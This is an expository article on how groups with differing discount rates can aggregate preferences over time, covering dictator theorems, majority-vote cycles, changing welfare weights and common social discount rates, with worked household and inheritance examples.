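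The first requirement is needed because, with private streams, the planner can change one person's consumption without changing anyone else's. If only Patience's stream varies, the others are indifferent, so the planner has to rank the alternatives as Patience does. Suppose Patience enjoys a restaurant meal less after eating out the night before. The planner's ranking of tomorrow's meals must then depend on tonight's, which violates history independence, the condition that the planner's ranking of the future not depend on the past. The planner's ranking of any one member's stream also has to be independent of the other members' streams. Roughly speaking, these two kinds of independence together leave addition as the only way to combine utilities.

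With private streams, unequal discount rates conflict with stationarity. Suppose a household with equal welfare weights can give either 10 units to Constantine or 9 to Patience on a given day. If the day is today, the gains count for 10 and 9, so the household favors Constantine. If it is tomorrow, they count for 5 and 7.2, so the household favors Patience. No choice of positive weights removes the conflict, because each day of delay multiplies the value of Constantine's gain by 0.5 and Patience's by 0.8.

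A dictator does not solve the problem here. A planner who followed Constantine alone would not care whether Patience got 9 units or nothing, even if giving Patience the 9 units left nobody else worse off. This violates the form of the Pareto condition that requires the planner to choose a plan if it benefits one member and harms no one. With a common stream, a dictator can satisfy this form almost completely, because it conflicts with the dictator's ranking only where the dictator is exactly indifferent.

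Zuber's planner ranks many more alternatives than Jackson and Yariv's group, and requirements that apply to more alternatives are harder to meet. The conflict is therefore more surprising when everybody must share one stream. Jackson and Yariv observe that a version of Zuber's theorem follows from theirs, because private streams include the case in which all members receive the same thing, but theirs does not follow from his. However, they assume that each member adds up exponentially discounted utility, while Zuber derives this as a condition that members must meet. Zuber also separates two demands that Jackson and Yariv combine. History independence and time consistency permit unequal discount rates, and only stationarity excludes them.

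Macroeconomists routinely use stationary welfare functions. A companion article, *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (Zuber 2011), reaches the same conclusion about this practice. Such a function respects the Pareto condition only if everyone discounts the future at the same constant rate and the planner adds up utilities, so an economist who uses one in effect assumes that people are equally patient.

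### The parallel with combining beliefs

Choices under uncertainty have a similar structure. A person who maximises expected utility adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, much as an exponential discounter multiplies each date's utility by a power of δ. Jackson and Yariv compare their theorem with the economist Philippe Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), which showed that, under certain conditions, a group cannot both respect the unanimous preferences of people with different beliefs and act on its own set of probabilities.

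A bet illustrates the difficulty. Two friends each bet 10 dollars on whether it will rain, and each pays a fee of 1 dollar. Each is 80 percent sure of winning, so each expects to gain 5 dollars and wants to go ahead. A planner who cares equally about both and assigns one probability to rain will reject the bet, whatever that probability is, because the bet only moves 10 dollars from one friend to the other, and the 2 dollars in fees are lost.

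The parallel is limited because differing beliefs cause a conflict only when people also want different things. If two people have the same utilities, but one puts the chance of rain at 20 percent and the other at 60, the group can use 40 percent and never overrule them when they agree. This works because an average of probabilities is a probability. Differences in impatience cause trouble even among people with identical tastes, since averaging exponential discount functions with different rates does not produce an exponential one. Jackson and Yariv stress that neither theorem can be turned into the other.

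Economists who work on beliefs have responded by weakening the Pareto condition, arguing that agreement deserves less respect when it rests on contradictory beliefs. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), some recent versions of the condition still require the group to add up utilities but don't restrict the group's beliefs.

### Voting on whole plans

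Groups often decide by majority vote, which avoids the household's reversals. A delay does not change any member's preference between two plans, so it does not change the vote. Majority rule has a different weakness, which Jackson and Yariv demonstrate with three people whose discount factors are 0, 1/2 and 1. Each person's utility equals their consumption, and they vote on three plans that cover three days. The example below assumes a basic consumption of 10 units a day.

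| Discount factor | Level plan: 10, 10, 10 | Late plan: 11, 4, 16 | Early plan: 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

The most and the least patient voters prefer the late plan to the level one, the two more patient voters prefer the level plan to the early one, and the two less patient voters prefer the early plan to the late one. The majority's preferences are therefore intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle, and each plan loses a majority vote to one of the others.

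Jackson and Yariv prove that majority rule is always intransitive if there are at least three members, all have the same continuous and increasing utility function, no majority shares a discount factor, and nothing restricts the plans that can come to a vote. The proof extends the method of designing changes in consumption. With as many dates as there are different discount factors, one can construct a change that gives each type of member any small gain or loss one likes. Divide the members into three blocks, any two of which make up a majority. Then design three changes, each of which costs one block a certain amount of utility and gives the other two blocks half that amount. Each change wins a majority. After all three, every block has gained twice and lost once, for a total of zero, and the group is back at its original plan. (Four people with four different factors cannot form such blocks,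 but four changes, each opposed by a different person, have the same effect.)

The result also holds for many voting rules that require more than a simple majority or give some members extra votes. Jackson and Yariv show that cycles remain even if the group can only choose how to spread a fixed budget over time, as long as each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before.

### Why the median member does not decide

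The median voter result does not guarantee that the member with the median discount factor will decide the group's choice. That result applies when voters choose a point on a line, such as a tax rate, and each of them likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. The median voter's favorite then beats every alternative. Here the voters differ only in their discount factors, but the plans they vote on do not lie on a line.

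Pakhnin works through an example with a fixed budget and logarithmic utility. Suppose that a third person with a discount factor of 0.65 joins Constantine and Patience, and that they have 100 units to consume over three days. The newcomer is the median member and prefers to consume 48.25, 31.36 and 20.39 units. Constantine and Patience would both rather take 0.4 units from the second day and add 0.2 to each of the others, Constantine for the extra consumption on the first day and Patience for the extra on the third. They outvote the newcomer two to one. For small changes like this, the gain to a member with discount factor d is proportional to (1 − d/0.65)², the same quadratic that ruled out a compromise discount factor. It is positive for anyone whose discount factor differs from the newcomer's.

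The economists Richard Boylan and Richard McKelvey had already found this weakness in models of economic growth. *Voting over economic plans* (Boylan and McKelvey 1995) shows that if a group can commit itself for at least three periods, then for any feasible plan there is a slightly different one that a majority prefers. *Political Competition in a Model of Economic Growth* (Boylan, Ledyard and McKelvey 1996) adds that any plan that is best for some constant discount factor loses to another plan either unanimously or with only one vote against. The two plans need to differ at no more than three consecutive dates. In a group of a thousand people with different discount factors, up to 999 would vote to depart from the median member's plan.

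The median member's plan can still win if the group votes on a limited set of plans. Pakhnin describes Beck's (1978) procedure, in which each member nominates one plan and the group votes only on the nominations. The members' favorite plans can be ordered from least to most patient, so the median member's plan beats each of the others. However, the group never considers the small changes to that plan that would defeat it.

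Voting day by day has the same result without restricting the plans in advance. Boylan and McKelvey find that a group that cannot commit to future consumption ends up with the median voter's plan. Pakhnin, Borissov and Puppe (2017) reach this outcome by having the group vote each day on what share of the remaining stock to consume. In the example, Constantine wants to consume 57 percent on the first day, the newcomer 48 percent and Patience 41 percent. These options do lie on a line, so the middle one, 48 percent, wins. On the second day the newcomer's preferred share, 61 percent of what is left, wins again, and the votes reproduce the newcomer's plan exactly.

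The outcome depends on whether members vote on shares or amounts. If they voted on amounts and took the amounts for later days as given, the budget would leave only one possible amount for today, so any plan that spent the whole budget could result.

Constantine and Patience would still like to move consumption from the second day to the first and third, but they cannot carry out the bargain without a way to commit to it. Once the extra first-day units are gone, Constantine has no reason to support a smaller share on the second day and would vote with the newcomer against Patience.

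## Consistency without a dictator when welfare weights change over time

A group without a dictator can avoid reversing its decisions if it changes its welfare weights over time. In their 2011 working paper, Jackson and Yariv concluded that groups without a dictator either need commitment devices or will reverse their decisions. Millner and Heal replied in 2016, and again in their 2018 journal article, that the dictator theorem does not support such a broad conclusion.

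The theorem rules out a stationary ranking for any group that respects unanimity and has no dictator. Such a group must therefore give up either consistency or invariance, but it can keep the other.

Jackson and Yariv mention invariance in a footnote on the two meanings of consistency. Millner and Heal reply that the footnote does not make clear how much depends on this assumption, since the theorem's main conclusion can fail without it. They add that the group's preferences may have to depend on the date even if no member's do.

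### The rule for updating weights

Suppose that on day t the group ranks streams by the weighted sum

w₁(t)U₁(c) + w₂(t)U₂(c) + … + wₙ(t)Uₙ(c)

where Uᵢ(c) is member i's discounted utility from stream c, counted from that day. Take two plans that begin with the same outcome today and continue tomorrow with either c or c′. Today's outcome adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels. The rest starts a day later, so member i values it at δᵢUᵢ(c) or δᵢUᵢ(c′). Today the group therefore ranks the two continuations by the sum of the terms wᵢ(t)δᵢUᵢ. Tomorrow it will rank them by the sum of the terms wᵢ(t + 1)Uᵢ. The two rankings agree on all continuations if tomorrow's weights are proportional to wᵢ(t)δᵢ.

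This is the first lemma in Millner and Heal's 2016 paper. A weighted sum stays consistent if the planner multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. After t periods,

wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)δᵢᵗ / (w₁(0)δ₁ᵗ + … + wₙ(0)δₙᵗ).

If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, the products on the second morning are 0.25 and 0.4, which rescale to 38 and 62 percent. Taking 10 units at once is then worth 10 to the household, and waiting a day for 15 is worth 0.385 × 7.5 + 0.615 × 12 = 10.27, so the household waits, as planned. Patience's new weight of 62 percent equals Patience's share of the remaining value in the original plan, so the change in weights was already part of that plan.

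On any given day, this household still discounts the near future at a higher rate than the distant future. Questioning it only on that day would therefore reveal the usual signs of present bias, even though the household never abandons a plan.

Consistency requires the weights to depend only on how much time has passed, because the derivation gives the same new weights whatever today's outcome was. This rules out weights that depend on everything the group has consumed so far, which Millner and Heal's journal article allows.

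Time invariance requires the weights to stay fixed. For the planner to be consistent as well, multiplying each weight by its member's discount factor and rescaling must leave the weights unchanged. That happens only if every member with a positive weight has the same discount factor, so Constantine and Patience must choose between time invariance and consistency.

Millner and Heal stated that the updating rule was both necessary and sufficient for consistency. Wei Ma's corrigendum (2023) shows by example that it is not always necessary, though it is when no two members share a discount rate. If a second person exactly like Constantine joins the household, the two rank everything identically, so the planner can depart from the rule by shifting weight between them without changing the household's choices. The correction does not weaken the objection to Jackson and Yariv, which requires only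 that the rule be sufficient.

### Fixed weights on lifetime utility

Millner and Heal's second lemma shows that these daily changes in the weights produce the same ranking as fixed weights applied to each member's lifetime utility, counted from the day the group started. Changing the weights to keep the planner consistent is therefore less arbitrary than it may seem.

On day t, member i's lifetime utility is the utility i has already had plus δᵢᵗUᵢ(c), where c is the stream still to come. The first part is the same for every available plan, so the comparison depends only on the sum of wᵢ(0)δᵢᵗUᵢ(c) across members. The weights wᵢ(0)δᵢᵗ are the same changing weights as before, apart from rescaling.

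If members discount exponentially, their own choices cannot show whether they care only about the future or about life as a whole, counted from some earlier date. They would rank the remaining options the same way in either case.

Conversely, a planner who adds up utilities afresh each day keeps the weights on future utility fixed but changes the weights on lifetime utility, doubling Constantine's every day and raising Patience's by only a quarter. Which of the two planners changes the weights therefore depends on whether the weights apply to future or lifetime utility.

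### Ada and Bertha

Millner and Heal use a story about identical twins to ask which planner is fairer. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, but both are single, childless and equally wealthy. On their 60th birthday they inherit a fortune from a cousin who left no will. A time-consistent planner gives each twin half and never needs to return. A time-invariant planner does the same but returns ten years later, when Ada has spent much more than Bertha. The planner reasons that the past decade cannot be changed and that the twins are otherwise as they were at 60, so it gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada to make their shares equal again.

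As an invented example, suppose each twin receives 1 million dollars, money earns 2 percent a year, and Ada discounts at 10 percent and Bertha at 2 percent. The 2015 version of Millner and Heal's paper uses a model with logarithmic utility and no final date, in which each person's yearly spending equals their discount rate times the money they have left.

| | Ada's money | Ada's yearly spending | Bertha's money | Bertha's yearly spending |
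|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 60 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| At 70, if the planner stays away | $449,000 | $44,900 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| At 70, after the time-invariant planner's visit | $725,000 | $72,500 | $725,000 | $14,500 |

In this model, an equal split is best for a planner who initially gives Ada five times Bertha's weight. The extra weight only offsets Bertha's lower discount rate, which makes a permanent gain in utility worth five times as much to her as to Ada. Millner and Heal show that only weights proportional to discount rates lead the planner to choose a division in which nobody wants to swap streams at the start.

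By the time the twins are 70, the consistent planner's ratio has fallen from 5 to 2.25. This matches the ratio of Ada's spending to Bertha's, so the planner has no reason to intervene. The time-invariant planner still uses a ratio of 5, so it moves about $275,000 from Bertha to Ada.

At 70, Ada would happily swap her money for her sister Bertha's. But at 60 she would not have swapped her whole stream of spending for Bertha's, because she could have chosen that stream and did not want it. Anyone who calls the situation at 70 unfair to Ada is ignoring the ten years in which she spent more than Bertha.

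Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha and suggest two possible reasons. People may still benefit from memories of past consumption, in which case a planner who ignored the past would misjudge how well off Ada is. Or the day of the inheritance may matter morally, so a fair division has to account for everything that followed from it.

The appeal to memory fits the mathematics poorly because the lifetime total discounts from the starting date. Ada's enjoyment at 60 therefore counts 2.7 times as much as equal enjoyment at 70, but one would expect memories of older pleasures to be fainter. The argument from the date of the inheritance does not have this problem.

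### What the past should count for

People who side with Bertha may also be thinking about responsibility, since Ada chose to spend the money, but the updating rule does not take this into account. Suppose a thief took Ada's million on the first day, she lived modestly for ten years, and the planner heard of it only when the twins were 70. The consistent planner's weights would be the same as before, because they depend only on discount rates and elapsed time. Ada would get 31 percent of the remaining money, the same share she has at 70 if she spends her inheritance freely.

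In *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, Hayashi (2011) uses the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to begin studying how past consumption could matter. Each insect starts the summer with 2 units of food, which it can eat or store. The ant eats one and saves the other, while the grasshopper eats both. In an ancient version of the fable, the ant keeps its last unit in winter and lets the grasshopper starve. In Disney's retelling, the ants take the grasshopper in and feed him.

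Hayashi sees a difficulty with both endings. If a consistent planner splits the winter food equally, that planner must already have approved, in summer, a plan that gives the ant 1 unit in summer and half a unit in winter, and the grasshopper 2 units in summer and half a unit in winter. That is hard to defend as a division of the whole year's food. Letting the ant keep all the winter food avoids this problem, but any justification has to refer to the summer, and a planner who looks only at the future sees just two hungry insects and one unit of food when winter comes.

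Hayashi also does not think it is enough to reply that the planner settled the matter in summer, because a planner who only carries out old judgments is a "slave" of the past and does no moral thinking in the present. Hayashi compares the planner to a court, which looks into the past to calculate fair compensation but reaches its own judgment. Hayashi therefore requires both consistency and that the principles behind the first judgment hold at every later date, although the weights may change.

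Some familiar principles fail this test, including anonymity, under which it makes no difference which member gets which future utility. If two members have had different utilities in the past, a planner who wants to raise the lowest lifetime utility has to know which member had which.

The principles that Hayashi keeps allow two types of planner. One simply adds up utilities, and if the members have different discount factors, this planner must update the weights by the same rule that Millner and Heal published five years later. The other dislikes inequality between the members' lifetime utilities. For this planner, member i's weight at a later date is proportional to

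wᵢ(0)e^(−λᵢPᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the utility i has already had, discounted from the start, and λᵢ is a positive number that reflects the planner's aversion to inequality. The more a member has already enjoyed, the less weight that member gets now.

Suppose that utility equals food, and that the ant and the grasshopper have the same discount factor δ, the same λ and equal initial weights. A planner who adds up utilities is indifferent to who eats the last unit. The inequality-averse planner gives all of it to the ant, whose total for the year is then 1 + δ, which is still no higher than the grasshopper's 2. The grasshopper gets none of it, as in the ancient fable, and the planner's reason for this still applies in winter. Such a planner would also give Ada more if she had been robbed than if she had spent her share.

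This solution is more complicated when members' discount factors differ, because a consistent planner has to multiply each member's weight λᵢ by δᵢ every period. The weights of impatient members therefore shrink faster, and even a planner who begins with one standard of equality for everybody cannot keep it. Hayashi also finds that, when discount factors differ, both types of planner must take account of the past or the date to be consistent.

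### Objections to the founders' weights

The twins' inheritance gives the planner an obvious starting date. Many groups have no such date, and the starting date they choose can affect their decisions. Suppose there are two households, each with a Constantine and a Patience. One household adopts equal weights on Monday and the other on Tuesday. On Tuesday, both can take 10 units at once or 15 a day later. The household that started on Monday values waiting at 10.27 units, so it waits. The one that started on Tuesday values waiting at 9.75 and takes the 10, even though its members have the same preferences and options as those in the first household.

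In their 2015 version, Millner and Heal describe this as a drawback of consistency, since the planner has to pick one special date and use it forever. The Monday household would make the same choices if it said it had started on Tuesday with weights of 38 and 62 percent. Choosing the date therefore means deciding on which day the members were entitled to equal weights, and the theory provides no basis for that decision.

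The falling weight of an impatient member is also harder to justify when everyone shares the same outcomes. Ada's weight falls while she enjoys her early spending, but Constantine's falls at the same speed whether or not Constantine has had anything in return. If the household has nothing to decide for ten days, Patience has 99 percent of the weight when the first decision comes up, though Constantine has gained nothing. Constantine would not have minded much on the first day, when utility ten days away was worth only a thousandth of immediate utility. On the tenth day that utility is immediate and Constantine cares about it fully, but the updating rule still discounts it as Constantine did on the first day.

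For this reason, Jackson and Yariv's remark about commitment still partly applies. Millner and Heal prove that a consistent ranking exists, but not that the members would keep using it. On the tenth day, for example, Constantine has good reason to ask for equal weights again.

People who join later raise a further problem, because the lemmas assume a fixed group. Suppose someone as impatient as Constantine joins on the tenth day. If the newcomer gets Constantine's weight, about 1 percent, they count for little because of an agreement they had no part in. If they get much more, the household's ranking changes and it may drop its plan. Consistency would require the founders to have set this person's weight in advance.

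### Why generations are different

In Millner and Heal's second story, a nation discovers an enormous oil deposit that will pay for public goods for many generations. In each generation, some citizens are "Avaricious" and discount the welfare of later generations heavily, while others are "Benevolent" and discount it lightly. In the 2015 version, the two groups are equal in size. If the nation keeps to the founders' weights, only the Benevolent view matters after a few generations. With discount rates of 3 and 1 percent a year, for example, an Avaricious citizen's opinion would count about a seventh as much as a Benevolent citizen's after a century, although half of the population would still be Avaricious.

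The lifetime-utility interpretation doesn't help here. Millner and Heal find it hard to believe that people alive today would be better off if their dead ancestors had consumed more and nothing else had changed, even though it is reasonable to say that Ada is better off for having had a good decade. They also doubt that a society's welfare should accumulate from a special first generation, however long ago it lived.

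With fixed weights, each generation would give both views their full weight but feel free to overturn its predecessors' plans. Millner and Heal concede that this ignores the wishes of the dead, who left the oil in the ground for a purpose. A ranking that respected both the dead and the living and had no special starting date would have to be stationary, so it could reflect only one view about how to discount later generations.

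In the 2015 version they expected most people to find time invariance morally attractive in the oil case, but in the 2018 article they defend it only as a description of what is likely to happen. The citizens alive at any time will probably decide how much oil to extract by some compromise between their own views. Past and future generations will influence the decision only through living people's concern for them. In the twins' case, by contrast, everyone the decision affects is present throughout, and Bertha would object if the planner forgot the past.

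The 2018 article describes a different approach for purely ethical judgments, in which the planner adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone who is ever born, with weights chosen on moral grounds. Each person's discount factor applies only to their own life, and the planner disregards citizens' opinions about how much later generations should count. This ranking is time consistent. However, Millner and Heal think the approach asks a lot of living citizens in setting those opinions aside, and note that it would be paternalistic if people take pleasure in expecting their descendants to do well.

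The argument for time invariance also depends on the mix of opinions staying the same from one generation to the next. If the Benevolent share of the population grew, the nation's ranking would change, even if every citizen always had the same weight.

A society can choose different properties for different decisions. The 2015 version includes a model in which the planner is consistent about how each generation divides consumption over its own lifetime, but reweighs the interests of different generations at every date.

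## Consistency by weakening the Pareto condition or fixing one discount rate

A household that updates its welfare weights keeps to its plans, but its choices depend on the date it began planning. Many economists prefer a single group discount factor that applies at every horizon and on every date. Consistency, invariance and stationarity then all hold, but by the dictator theorem the group must either follow one member or sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Most of the proposals below allow some overruling but differ on when it is justified.

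### Counting the members of later generations

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) requires the planner to follow a preference only if everyone in the present and all later generations shares it. In the model, each person lives for one period, cares about what later generations consume, and has a child with the same tastes and discount function. The planner discounts exponentially and gives positive weight to every person in every generation.

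This condition is much weaker than ordinary unanimity. The three-date change that ruled out a compromise factor of 0.65 adds 0.4125 units today, removes 1.3 tomorrow and adds 1 the day after. Constantine and Patience both want it. But if their children take over tomorrow, the children would lose 1.3 at once and gain 1 a day later, which is worth −0.8 to Constantine's child and −0.5 to Patience's. Because the children object, the condition allows a planner with a factor of 0.65 to reject the change.

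Feng and Ke show that a planner meets the condition exactly when it uses a weighted sum of the utilities of all present and future people, with no negative weights. Adding up only the present generation's utilities produces present bias. Tomorrow's people don't value today's consumption, so including them raises the value of tomorrow's consumption relative to today's, and the right weights cancel the bias.

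Such weights are easy to find for a planner with a discount factor of 0.9. If Constantine and Patience each have a weight of 1, and Constantine values tomorrow's utility at 0.5, then Constantine's child needs a weight of 0.4 to bring the total to 0.9. Patience's child needs only 0.1. Each later generation gets 90 percent of the weight of the one before, so the grandchildren get 0.36 and 0.09. In Constantine's family, utility two days away then counts for 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.81, which is 0.9², as exponential discounting requires.

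If the planner's discount factor is below 0.8, Patience's child would need a negative weight. When everyone has the same utility function and the horizon is finite, the planner can avoid this by giving Patience's family very little weight and giving Constantine's descendants enough weight to compensate. Any discount factor above 0.5, the least patient member's, is then possible.

Over a long horizon this stops working. Suppose the present members' weights add up to 1 and Patience has 10 percent. Patience alone contributes 0.1 × 0.8ᵗ to the value of utility t days away. From the twelfth day on, that exceeds 0.65ᵗ, the total value that a planner with a factor of 0.65 is supposed to assign. A smaller weight only postpones the problem, so over an infinite horizon no factor below 0.8 works.

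Differences in taste have the same effect over short horizons. Suppose Constantine's family cares only about concerts and Patience's only about a garden. Giving up 1 unit of garden today for 1.4 tomorrow is worth 0.12 to Patience and 1.4 to Patience's child. Constantine's family is indifferent, but would favor the exchange if it came with a slightly longer concert each day. A planner with a discount factor of 0.65 values the garden exchange at −0.09 and would refuse it against everyone's wishes. Feng and Ke prove that if no member's utility function is a combination of the others', the planner must be more patient than the most patient member. If several families share each taste and the horizon is finite, the threshold is lower. It is the highest discount factor among the families that are least patient within their taste.

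Feng and Ke's theorem sets only a lower bound on the planner's discount factor, though they take it to support the near-zero discount rate in the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government. For the household, factors of 0.81 and 0.99 both satisfy the bound, and one exceptionally patient person can raise it for a whole society. In a supplement, Feng and Ke show that the bound still applies to the distant future if the planner need not discount exponentially. If patience varies between generations, the bound becomes the highest long-run discount factor in any of them.

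The main objection is that the planner may overrule everyone alive. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would give up 10 units today for 11.5 tomorrow, which it values at 10.35. Constantine values the later amount at 5.75 and Patience at 9.2, so both would refuse. Feng and Ke consider this an advantage when living people would damage the environment for their own benefit. They also list economists who thought policy should reflect only the preferences of people now alive, including Otto Eckstein, Joe Bain and Stephen Marglin.

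The proposal is harder to defend for a household whose members will still be there tomorrow. One can treat a person's later selves as separate people, but then Constantine's later selves can block something Constantine wants now. Treating selves as separate people is more appealing when the person is present-biased. Feng and Ke show that judging such a person's welfare by their long-run discount factor alone never contradicts a preference that all the person's selves share. This result supports a common practice among economists, who often judge welfare this way.

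### Agreement and worst cases across a set of rates

In *On Multiple Discount Rates*, Chambers and Echenique (2018) start with a given set of discount factors, such as those recommended by a panel of experts, and ask how to rank utility streams without choosing one factor from the set.

The most cautious answer is to rank one stream above another only if it is worth more under every discount factor in the set. Adding 1 unit today, removing 2 tomorrow and adding 1 the day after passes this test for any group, because the change is worth 1 − 2δ + δ² = (1 − δ)², which is positive for anyone who discounts at all. But the rule is incomplete. It doesn't rank 10 units today against 15 tomorrow, for example, because Constantine and Patience disagree.

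The agreement rule is stationary, since adding the same outcome to the start of two streams changes no member's preference between them. It is also consistent wherever it gives a ranking, because members who agree today about tomorrow's options will still agree tomorrow. But the household has to act even when its members disagree. It could keep its current plan until everyone wants to change it. Heal and Millner point out that an efficient plan is stable under such a rule, because no alternative would get unanimous support. However, the outcome depends heavily on which plan the household started with. Chambers and Echenique note that incomplete rankings of this kind lead to status quo bias.

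The worst-case rule, which they call maxmin, ranks every pair of streams. It values a stream at the lowest of

(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …)

over all factors δ in the set. As before, multiplying by 1 − δ puts the members on an equal footing. A household that applied this rule to single rewards reversed its choices in an earlier example, and it can also abandon a plan for a whole stream. Suppose it gets 10 units today and must choose what follows from tomorrow on: either 2 units every day, or nothing for one day and 3.9 units every day after that.

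| | Constantine's value | Patience's value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: 10, then 2 every day | 6.00 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Today: 10, then 0, then 3.9 every day | 5.98 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Tomorrow: 2 every day | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tomorrow: 0, then 3.9 every day | 1.95 | 3.12 | 1.95 |

Today the household plans to wait for the 3.9, because the 10 units leave Constantine well off and Patience has the lower value. By the next morning the 10 units are gone, so Constantine now has the lower value from waiting, and the household takes the steady 2.

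Chambers and Echenique identify the principles that lead to each complete rule. All their rules respect unanimity among the experts. If adding the same utility stream to both options must never change their ranking, the planner has to use a weighted average of the experts' valuations, as in the household's sum. The worst-case rule instead follows from a limited form of stationarity. Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* gives an example: if a stream that begins 0, 4, 4, 0, −1 is as good as 1 unit in every period, it must still be as good after a period with 1 unit is added at the start. With neither requirement, the planner may consider several weighted averages and use the lowest.

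These rules are complete, but a planner who applies the average or the worst case again each day can reverse earlier decisions whenever more than one discount factor affects the result. The worst-case rule also gives great power to whichever expert is most pessimistic about a plan.

### One rate for everyone

A planner could also ignore the members' discount factors and apply one factor g to everyone's utility. With welfare weights w₁ and w₂, the weighted sum for two members becomes

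v(c₀) + gv(c₁) + g²v(c₂) + …, where v = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

This is ordinary exponential discounting, so the planner is consistent, and it is not dictatorial because v combines both members' tastes. In the earlier example, a reward is worth 10 to each member, while a later one is worth 26 to Constantine and 10 to Patience. The household that added up discounted utilities waited when the first reward was available at once, but not when both were a day further off. With g = 0.65, the later reward is worth 23.4 and the earlier one 20 in the first case, and 15.21 and 13 in the second, so the household waits in both. If the members' tastes are identical, however, v is that shared taste, and the only compromise left is the planner's choice of g.

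The ethical case for a common rate goes back at least to the 1920s. Arthur Pigou blamed impatience on a defect in how people see the future, and Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. On this view, a pleasure does a person the same good whenever it occurs, so the person's impatience is irrelevant to welfare. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that the rate for pure impatience must be the same within and between generations, and that it could plausibly be zero.

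A planner whose rate of impatience is zero can still discount money if people will be richer later. The zero rate applies only to utility that is certain to arrive, so it does not settle how to treat risks, such as the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy a benefit.

*Valuing the future* (2003) states the opposing principle that economic policy should respect individuals' preferences unless there are very good reasons not to. Suppose the planner uses g = 0.99 and can replace 10 units today with 10.2 tomorrow. The planner values the later amount at 10.1 and makes the exchange, though Constantine values it at only 5.1 and Patience at 8.16. If the units are Constantine's own consumption and affect nobody else, the exchange is plainly paternalistic. The objection has less force when the later units go to people not yet born, because the living are then discounting someone else's consumption.

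People who accept a common discount rate must still agree on its value. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, zero was the most common recommendation for pure time preference, but the median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). The 50 especially distinguished economists to whom Weitzman put his question about interest rates still disagreed. Their answers had a mean of 4.09 percent and a standard deviation of 3.07, much like those of the full sample. A planner can average such answers into a single rate and remain consistent, but averaging the discount factors they imply at each horizon would again make the discount rate fall as the horizon lengthens.

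Market interest rates are another possible source of a common rate. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, examines four reasons economists have given for using these rates and finds that philosophers have correctly criticised three but misunderstood the fourth.

Many public institutions commit to a fixed schedule of discount rates even though the people who run them change. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what could justify this and develops a framework in which discounting stays fixed while tastes vary. A fixed rate does not prevent every reversal, because a new director who cares more about parks than concerts may drop the previous director's plans even if both discount at the same rate.

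### Agreement for the same reasons

Economists who study beliefs call agreement that rests on contradictory opinions "spurious unanimity", as with the two friends who each expected to win their bet about rain. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) describes two standard responses to such cases, which are to weaken the Pareto condition or to weaken the requirements for a group to count as rational.

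Hayashi and Lombardi apply the idea to patience. Their condition, consensus Pareto, requires the group to prefer one plan to another only when every member would gain from it at every member's discount factor. Constantine and Patience must each gain at both 0.5 and 0.8.

This excludes the loan from the first section, in which Patience gives Constantine one unit today for one and a half tomorrow. Constantine gains 0.25 at a factor of 0.5 but would lose 0.2 at Patience's factor, while Patience gains 0.2 but would lose 0.25 at Constantine's. A planner that weighs the two equally and uses a single factor is indifferent to the loan, because the loan only moves units between them on each day. If the loan involved a small fee, the planner would reject it, just as the planner rejected the bet.

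Consensus Pareto still requires the planner to accept the three-date change that every member likes, because Constantine and Patience have the same utility function and each gains 0.0125 at either discount factor. A planner with a factor of 0.65 rejects the change and so violates even this weaker condition. Constantine mainly values the extra consumption today and Patience the extra in two days, but this does not count as a difference in reasons under consensus Pareto.

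Hayashi and Lombardi prove that if members' discount factors are all different and their tastes are sufficiently diverse, then under consensus Pareto the group can average its members' utility functions but must use one member's discount factor. If the group must also treat members alike and respond smoothly to small changes in their preferences, it gives everyone's tastes equal weight and always picks the discount factor at the same rank, such as the lowest, the median or the highest.

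A weaker Pareto condition would permit a compromise. Suppose the group has to follow its members only when they would gain at every discount factor between 0.5 and 0.8, including factors that no member has. The three-date change is worth −0.01 at 0.65, so the household would not have to accept it and could use 0.65 or any other constant factor in that range. *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (Chambers and Echenique, 2020) characterises the comparisons that come out the same way at every factor in such an interval. But it is odd for the household to reject a change both members want because of a discount factor neither of them has.

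The analogy with beliefs is also open to question. At most one of the friends can be right about the rain, whereas Constantine and Patience can both know exactly what the loan will bring and still want it. Hayashi and Lombardi reply that nobody can prove a subjective probability wrong either. They add that patience depends partly on upbringing, education and income, for which people are not fully responsible, and that society need not endorse agreements that rest on such differences. They concede that the final judgment is ideological. Their argument also seems incomplete, since upbringing shapes tastes too, and consensus Pareto does not correct for differences in taste.

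*Decreasing Impatience* (2021) imposes the Pareto condition only on single rewards at single dates. This restricted condition, time consistency and an independence condition together require the group's discount function to be a geometric mean of its members'. For Constantine and Patience with equal weights, the daily factor is the square root of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.632, at every horizon. The household would still refuse the three-date change, so it can rely on this result only if it is willing to overrule its members' shared preferences about streams.

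*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers prizes that arrive at a random date. In this setting, a group can be stationary and respect unanimity without a dictator if it does not have to maximise expected discounted utility. The group replaces the random date with an average of the certain delays that its members consider equivalent. If one member regards a lottery over dates as equivalent to a delay of 6 days and another as equivalent to 8, the group could treat it as a delay of 7. Postponing every lottery by a day adds one day to each of these delays, so the group's ranking of the lotteries stays the same.

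### Planners who may change their minds

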